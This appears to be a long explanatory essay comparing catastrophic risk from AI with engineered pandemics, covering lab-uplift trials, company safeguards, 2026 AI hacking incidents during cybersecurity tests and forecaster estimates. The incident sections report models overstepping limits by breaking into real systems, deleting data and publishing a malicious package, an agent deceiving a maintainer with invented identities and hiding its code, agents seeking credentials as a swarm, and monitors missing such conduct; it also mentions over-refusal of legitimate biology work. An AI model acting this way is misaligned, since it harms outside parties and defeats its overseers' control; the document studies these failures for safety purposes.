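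Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
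| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard a task is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so the ranking of their accuracy could be partly due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%, although AI had passed the virology test months earlier. This survey had different respondents and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that experts who learned of the test result would have moved to 1.5%. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median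 fell to 0.2%.

The respondents then imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the risk. There is a simple way to make sense of this. Suppose a share *f* of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success, while the rest, such as accidents and attacks by trained scientists, stays the same. If AI multiplies novices' success by *k*, the total risk grows by a factor of

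1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

If *k* is 5 and the risk rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, *f* is about one third. On this reading, the respondents thought most of the danger came from people who already had the skills or who faced obstacles that a better adviser would not remove.

### From 2025 models to 2026 models

Active Site tested models that are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and METR argues that studies this slow cannot keep up with commercial releases. METR proposes repeating them about twice a year.

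*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the trial's records by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, suggests that the age of the models matters. It draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. One core task began with choosing components, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people took a workable plan into the laboratory. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made poor laboratory skills seem to be the main problem.

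If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was 41%, about twice what the earlier count implied. The AI models had often given wrong advice, so some failures that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill came from wrong information. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

This is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds, but we can't tell from it how large the effect would be today. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful in the lab, in which case others would have done worse with the same plan. Better advice on one step also doesn't make the other steps easier. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030, but forecasters in this field have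 underestimated AI before.

METR adds that a trial like this could understate how much AI helps outside the laboratory. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though one might have helped it spot a problem. Real attackers could have more practice with AI and more than eight weeks. But they could have worse equipment and nobody supplying their materials, so the trial may also overstate the danger.

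Newer systems can also do part of the work themselves. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents built on seven leading models could choose and run specialist biology software, which normally takes an expert. Many chose the right kind of program about 80% of the time when the question was simple, but all did worse when they had to apply that knowledge to a realistic project. The agents could run the software, though most did so unreliably. Such agents might widen access for beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that they might also "raise the ceiling" by letting an expert try far more designs than before, an effect that a trial with novices cannot measure.

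### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept that AI has become very good at answering biology questions, but object that getting answers was never the main obstacle to an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor, argue that anyone who says AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. A high score on a written test provides neither, because an attacker must also obtain materials, find somewhere to work, carry out the work and avoid being caught.

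Laboratory work has advanced more slowly than AI models. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that an OpenAI model designed and ran 36,000 experiments through a commercial automated laboratory. But she found that such laboratories can handle only certain kinds of work, and that the gap between what AI can compute and what anyone can do in a laboratory "remains a significant constraint".

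In November 2026 scientists in Shanghai described a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to build and stock the laboratory and help when equipment failed. The system shows that users can do without some practical skill if other people have already built that skill into the machinery. An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory, and its operators could check who its users were and what they requested.

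Active Site's results only partly support the sceptics. With or without AI, more than nine in ten novices failed to finish the core tasks in seven or eight weeks, even though the organisers had provided the laboratory and materials and had simplified some of the tasks. The tasks were also separate exercises, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. This suggests that a real attack would be much harder than the trial. However, five people with almost no experience finished the core tasks without AI, and more than half of the group working without AI learned to grow cells. As Jia and colleagues argue, inexperience will stop most beginners but is a poor defence against a determined few.

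If the difficulty of getting materials is what holds attackers back, governments can make those materials harder to get. In February 2026 a Republican and a Democratic US senator introduced a bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. Teran reports doubts about whether comparing orders with known threats will be enough once AI can help design unfamiliar ones. Even an imperfect check would hinder the beginners whom AI might help most.

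### Company safeguards and the people who already have laboratories

AI companies no longer say that their best models are too weak to matter. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each judged that its new model could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in creating a new catastrophic weapon. Teran reports that Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk from its model "very low but not negligible", while SecureBio was unsure how hard the safeguards on OpenAI's model would be to bypass.

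The main safeguards are *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Tests had shown that those models could give skilled users little help. Anthropic is no longer confident that this is true of its newer models, so it has put wider restrictions on some of them, including Claude Fable 5. Both companies also reserve some biological abilities for approved users.

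In tests by Lee and colleagues, safeguards of this kind often made models that companies keep under their own control refuse tasks involving viruses. But classifiers protect only the models they are attached to. Anthropic warns that when another developer trains a model on Claude's answers, that model can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

Anthropic's September 2026 document also describes five cases in which working scientists used its models for research that could support biological weapons. Several of the cases had links to state programmes. Anthropic believes no AI company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

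In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application for gain-of-function research. Anthropic then found that the request had come through an intermediary serving dozens of researchers, some with military connections. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a pathogen with pandemic potential. The safeguards had limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks.

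The third researcher used a much stronger model to draft an entire funding application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved the design of toxins, which do not spread from person to person, and most of that work went ahead because the classifiers were not built to stop it. The same research could lead to painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably distinguish between those aims. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is to check who the users are.

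These cases are weak evidence that AI has brought an attack closer, and Anthropic says they do not show that any threat is imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its judgements. It also sells access to approved users, so the remedy it recommends suits its business, though that doesn't make the remedy wrong.

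The cases do show how much the trials of novices leave out. These researchers already had training, colleagues and laboratories, so they could already do most of the practical work, and faster planning could save them real time. But a state with all those resources could run a weapons programme without AI, as the Soviet Union did. The uplift would be the difference AI made to that programme. Anthropic estimated uplift in only one of the cases, and called it "limited".

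### AI in defence and medicine

The same abilities help the people trying to prevent and treat disease. Teran describes a free protein-design program that is about ten times faster than its predecessor and has designed proteins that attach to their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs do. OpenAI has built a model for biology and drug discovery, and the vaccine maker Moderna is among its first users. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI is changing everyday public health work and outbreak monitoring. The British government has announced an AI biosecurity laboratory. Lloyd writes in *The UK announces a new AI biosecurity lab* (2026) that it could detect threats earlier and speed up medical research, though it is too new to have results.

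Defenders also need more than knowledge. AI may suggest a promising drug in days, but people still have to test it on patients, manufacture it and deliver it to millions. A contagious disease, once released, can spread without further work by the attacker. But defenders can work openly, share results and use the world's best-equipped laboratories.

Safeguards can reduce this benefit. Researchers told Teran that AI models often refuse legitimate biological work. METR therefore wants safeguards built and tested before a trial shows they are urgently needed, so that companies have time to reduce mistaken refusals.

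## Whether AI systems can be kept under control

Filters and customer checks can stop a person from getting dangerous help, but they do little about an AI system that goes beyond what people want. The argument that AI is the greater danger depends on people building systems they cannot correct. If people can keep control of these systems, most of the remaining danger is misuse, and much of the reason for ranking AI above biotechnology disappears.

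This dispute relied heavily on thought experiments until 2026, when several developers found that their models had entered real computer systems without permission. Such incidents could be a sign that a system carelessly does harm while trying to finish its task, deceives people, or seeks power by gathering money, access or influence. Power-seeking is closest to what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and deception would make it harder to notice.

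### What happened in the tests

All the incidents came from cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the safeguards meant to stop the model from hacking, so that they can measure the most it can do. The models had been told to attack something, but they attacked the wrong targets.

OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later and reported a fourth incident in September. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI models, published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered Meta's announcement the next day, and Google confirmed its own incidents in September.

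| Models | How they reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Got around OpenAI's controls | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems |
| Four Claude models | A mistake in a test built by a partner | Entered real outside systems in four incidents |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models tested by UK AISI | UK AISI allowed it | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |
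| A Meta model | A testing partner's mistake | Exploited a weakness in an outside service |
| Google's Gemini | A testing partner's mistake | Entered three companies' systems |

These cases are less independent than they look. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran the Gemini test and confirmed that the same security issues had led to incidents with other companies' models. The open connections were therefore partly the same mistake repeated. But a model with internet access doesn't have to attack anyone, so each model's behaviour once online is still separate evidence.

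Google's case is the mildest. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, and the model stopped once it detected that it had entered real companies' systems. Kerns (2026) notes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information. This looks more like mistaken identity than a loss of control.

### Carelessness

In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions wrongly told each model that it had no internet access and did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. In July, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, it also blamed two faults in the models. One was recklessness, where a model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, where a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying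 on.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model decided that it was inside a complete copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

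Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine suspicious software in isolation, but one of the systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter its owner's live database.

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

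Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and reran the model to find out what would have stopped it. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger hints that the target was real raised how often it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Stating flatly that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the rules stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

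This is good evidence of recklessness. Mythos 5 would usually obey a clear instruction, but a few steps of its own work could be enough to make it disregard that instruction. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. However, the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a model would have been correct to think the situation was fake.

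### Deception

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. It also found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

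In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

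Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI thinks the deception emerged because it helped with the task. The institute had given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there, and in some runs a faulty instruction made it appear that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the information it needed.

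It is less clear that the agent was lying if it believed that the maintainer was a character in an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a sincere belief that everything was fake cannot fully explain its behaviour. They found similar results in other companies' models.

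In its own study, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers it was told would stay private, and in 13% of other answers. The company did not consider this a large effect, so it is only weak evidence that the model withheld something.

The UK case is strong evidence that a model may deceive a stranger as a means to an end, but much weaker evidence that a model would hide a long-term plan from its developers, as Ord's scenario requires. Monitoring helps, but Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues expect invalid justifications to make monitoring harder.

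### Seeking power

The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to power-seeking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company had meant to keep apart began to communicate, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access, information and credentials that might help the group. Agents eventually gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

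This is a small example of what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since access is useful for almost any goal. Mythos 5 provided another when it went looking for cryptocurrency. It wanted an email account, signing up for one required a phone number, and the number cost money. In both cases the resources were a means of finishing a task. OpenAI blames cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. None of these is a wish for power, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI systems to have such a wish.

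The test's difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The swarm was also far less united than the single determined planner in MIRI's argument. Agents got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. One reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another recognised that it should not harm a real company and paused, but continued when a different agent told it to go ahead, although that agent had no authority to give permission. A group of AI systems could therefore do something that some of its members would have avoided alone.

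OpenAI had run the test without many of its usual protections. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test, which is a reason to expect fewer incidents among ordinary users. But better controls will not help much if nobody acts on what they reveal. One team at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs in late May, yet the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious those signs were.

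### Decisions about release

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. A month later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

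"Deception" could mean anything from overstating progress to hiding a dangerous plan, so the decision is weak evidence about what the model was trying to do. It is better evidence about OpenAI, which held back a system that misbehaved in tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do, even though this put it at some disadvantage. The decision also suggests that newer models are not automatically better behaved.

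Anthropic had earlier made the opposite choice with Mythos 5, releasing a version trained without exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a limit instead of working around it. It had also trained a version with them, but staff found the one without them much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, it had only weak evidence that they helped, and some evidence that they made the model lazy. Even so, people who think human choices are the real danger worry about this kind of decision.

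In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

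These employees can see systems that outsiders cannot test, so their doubts deserve some weight. But the report gives no figure for "many" and does not establish whether the models were careless, deceptive or power-seeking. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic acknowledged. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### From break-ins to catastrophe

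Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman in 2023, has criticised claims of this kind. To take over the internet, agents would have to keep control of vast numbers of machines with different owners and defences while people disconnected and repaired them. No agent in the 2026 tests came close to doing this. PyPI, the repository that carried Mythos 5's malicious package, removed it within an hour, and a volunteer stopped the UK attack by refusing some code.

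In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, the remedy is ordinary security, such as isolating tests properly. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but adds that a model should still behave well when other protections fail.

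Others suspected the companies were showing off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing", and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether it was a stunt. The best evidence against this suspicion comes from UK AISI, which has no model to sell and found worse behaviour in its own tests.

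The sceptics' strongest evidence is that people misusing AI agents have so far done more damage than agents exceeding their instructions. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, describes an attacker who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. The attacker set the tasks and left the AI to work out the steps.

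Those who fear loss of control reply that the same faults would matter more in a more capable system. A maintainer who sees through today's fake identities might not see through better ones. The number of tasks also matters. If agents badly exceeded their instructions once in every million long tasks, and companies ran ten million such tasks a day, there would be ten serious failures a day. Most would be harmless if the agents were weak, but a single failure could be disastrous if they were powerful enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the 2026 incidents as warning shots.

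The reply assumes that the faults will persist as systems improve, and the evidence on this is mixed. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Developers can evidently reduce a fault once they know about it. But Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so a system that scores well on tests designed afterwards may still fail in ways those tests don't cover.

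The incidents also do not confirm MIRI's fear that a system will behave well in tests and badly once it has a real chance of taking over. In the most serious cases, models behaved badly while usually describing the situation as a test in their written reasoning. Testers still cannot assume that a model will behave better when the target is real.

### Deaths in biology, near misses in AI

Past deaths show that pathogens can kill on a large scale. Large deliberate attacks are very rare, however, and it is uncertain whether people could make a pathogen much worse than those found in nature, or whether anyone who could would use it.

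The evidence about AI is almost the reverse. Failures are common, but no AI system acting on its own has caused anything like a catastrophe. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page gives the UK case an incident number above 1,600, but the database covers many kinds of failure and misuse, so this is not a count of systems escaping control. People have died where armed forces relied on AI to choose targets, as in the strike on the Iranian school, but people ordered those attacks. The 2026 test incidents caused no known deaths.

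Judged against Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control, the near misses are good evidence that some models will exceed their limits and that people will give them opportunities to do damage. The evidence that models can defeat human oversight is much weaker. OpenAI's agents got past several of the company's controls, but people could still shut them down.

The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. Under the same calculation that gave 3.7% for biological attacks, two years of widespread AI agent use without a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about 78%. The systems used in those years were also weaker than the ones people worry about.

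AI researchers have the advantage of being able to rerun a near miss. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with different evidence, instructions and models to find out what changed the result. Nobody can replay the Sverdlovsk leak or release a pathogen to see how a city would respond. Researchers can therefore learn about controlling AI much faster than they can learn about deliberate pandemics, but AI systems are also changing faster than pathogens do.

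## What forecasters and expert panels have estimated

No pathogen or AI system has ever ended a civilisation, so researchers can't work out how likely either is to do so directly from past outbreaks and near misses, and have asked people to estimate the probabilities. Three well-known sets of estimates cover both dangers. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference in Oxford. Ord gave his own figures in *The Precipice* in 2020. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced separate figures for superforecasters and experts. The table uses the figures that Hadshar and Williams report, with medians for the tournament groups.

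| Date | Group | Outcome and deadline | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% (1 in 10) | 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – |
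| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 2022 | Biorisk experts | Extinction by 2100 | – | 1.01%, including natural pathogens |

A dash means that the row covers only specialists in the other field.

Ord's figures should be higher than the others even if everyone agreed on the facts, because he allowed 20 more years and counted permanent disasters that leave survivors. The 2008 participants gave the same 5% for AI killing a billion people as for AI killing everyone, which suggests they thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would leave no survivors.

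### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. Later they worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their figures. Each team summarised the best case for its median forecast and the reasons someone might go higher or lower. The AI figures in the table come from the final stage.

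The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a forecast of survival to 2100 would take decades to check. For questions with deadlines after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but predicted medians of 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts would score very well, because those predictions were almost exactly right. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

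People who score well on this measure tend to be good at short-range forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether they are good at forecasting events decades away. In the tournament, they were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters (only 16 people) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts, so they may just know one another's opinions.

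The organisers hoped discussion would bring the two groups together, but the estimates of extinction risk from superforecasters and AI experts still differed by almost a factor of eight. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format. In comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says the organisers spread the discussion across 59 questions and asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. If he is right, better-informed people with more time might still reach agreement.

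### How large AI's lead is

According to Williams, every group in the tournament thought biology was less likely than AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters judged AI about 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than either, and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, lower than AI but higher than engineered pathogens.

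AI's lead grows because, on the superforecasters' figures, an AI catastrophe was about 14 times as likely to end in extinction as a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen (17.8% against 1.25%). The lead for extinction is the lead for catastrophe multiplied by that ratio:

(2.13 ÷ 0.8) × (17.8 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 2.7 × 14 ≈ 38.

The superforecasters' ratio of 38 is far higher than the others. The estimate for AI is 2.5 times the biological one in the 2008 survey and three times in Ord's figures. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate for AI was about three times the biorisk experts' estimate for pathogens. The superforecasters' ratio is higher mainly because they thought extinction from biology so unlikely. They put the risk from all pathogens, natural and engineered, at 0.012%, about one eighty-fourth of the biorisk experts' figure.

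A small change in the superforecasters' answers would remove most of this gap. If their median for engineered pathogens had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, AI's lead would have been less than fourfold. Few people have practice in telling such small chances apart. However, the agreement among the other estimates is not very strong evidence for a lead of about threefold, because Ord was a colleague of Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford and the tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk.

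The size of AI's lead over biology as a cause of catastrophe depends on whether natural pathogens are included. Superforecasters put the chance of natural pathogens killing a tenth of humanity at 1%, slightly above the 0.8% for engineered ones. Together these come to 1.8%, close to the 2.13% for AI. The 0.8% figure is better for comparing AI with human misuse, though it includes accidents with engineered pathogens as well as attacks.

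Ord disagrees with the superforecasters about how much more dangerous engineered pandemics are than natural ones. He thought engineered pandemics were about 330 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought they were less than six times as likely to cause extinction. Someone who expects engineers to overcome the natural limits on disease will find Ord's ratio easier to believe.

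Superforecasters also expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2050. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, which is about a third of their estimate for 2100. For nuclear war, their 2030 estimate was 0.5%, fifty times their figure for AI. A government that accepted these estimates could therefore rank nuclear war far above AI when planning for the next few years.

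### Thin evidence on biology

The AI and biology figures came from different procedures. The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that participants would come up with dangerous ideas while explaining their answers. They asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons or debate. The superforecasters' AI estimates therefore followed months of debate that their biology estimates lacked. Debate might not have changed the biology estimates much, since it did little to settle the disagreement over AI.

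Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only seven completed the last one, which produced the 1.01% in the table. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so replacing one or two participants could have changed it considerably. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the group was probably more worried about extinction than typical biosecurity specialists because of how it recruited them.

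The two groups agreed much more closely where they had history to work from. Many forecasters estimated from past epidemics that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries. At that rate, or roughly 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such event by 2100 is about 21%. Both groups gave lower estimates for natural pathogens, 8% from experts and 4% from superforecasters, because medicine and public health have improved. Those estimates differ by a factor of two, while the groups' estimates of extinction from pathogens differ by a factor of 84.

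### What forecasters got wrong by 2025

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172, on subjects including AI, biological weapons and renewable energy. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

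| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not sceptical of all new technology. They were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

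The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their figure for AI, and their own later answers suggest roughly by how much. After the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement is about what such systems would do, or what people would do with them, which test scores don't resolve.

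Faster AI progress would also affect the biology figures. Experts surveyed in 2025 thought certain AI abilities could raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If AI makes attacks easier, correcting the forecasters' mistake would raise the estimates for both dangers, and AI's lead over biology could grow or shrink.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about extinction. A strong link would have been a reason to trust the optimists or the pessimists, but the correlations were all close to zero. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

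The institute contacted some participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not change their forecasts. By contrast, users of the forecasting website Metaculus raised their estimate for an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Newer surveys of experts, such as the 2025 one on epidemics, have tended to cover one danger in more detail, so they are useful for policy on that danger but can't replace the 2022 comparison. The institute has announced a continuing panel on AI progress and a study of expert views on biological weapons.

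### Whether anyone can test these odds

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, rejects such numbers altogether. According to 凤凰网, she argues that putting the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% is unscientific because nobody can confirm or disprove the figure.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle whether the superforecasters or the AI experts better estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to one, because they gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then and the AI experts gave 97%.

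Others, like the engineer Jake Gold, object to the lack of data. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls these probabilities "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge of this risk that would make their guesses better than anyone else's. The estimates also vary widely. According to *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026), Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, said his estimate moved between 5% and 50%. Hubinger, who gave more than 10% in September, had once put existential risk from AI at around 80%. His two figures need not conflict, because the recent one covers only the death of all humans within ten years.

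Published estimates differ even more widely. Hadshar lists researcher James Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% risk of extinction from AI by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI and lower than every estimate for biology in the table. Whether AI ranks first therefore depends on whose estimates one uses.

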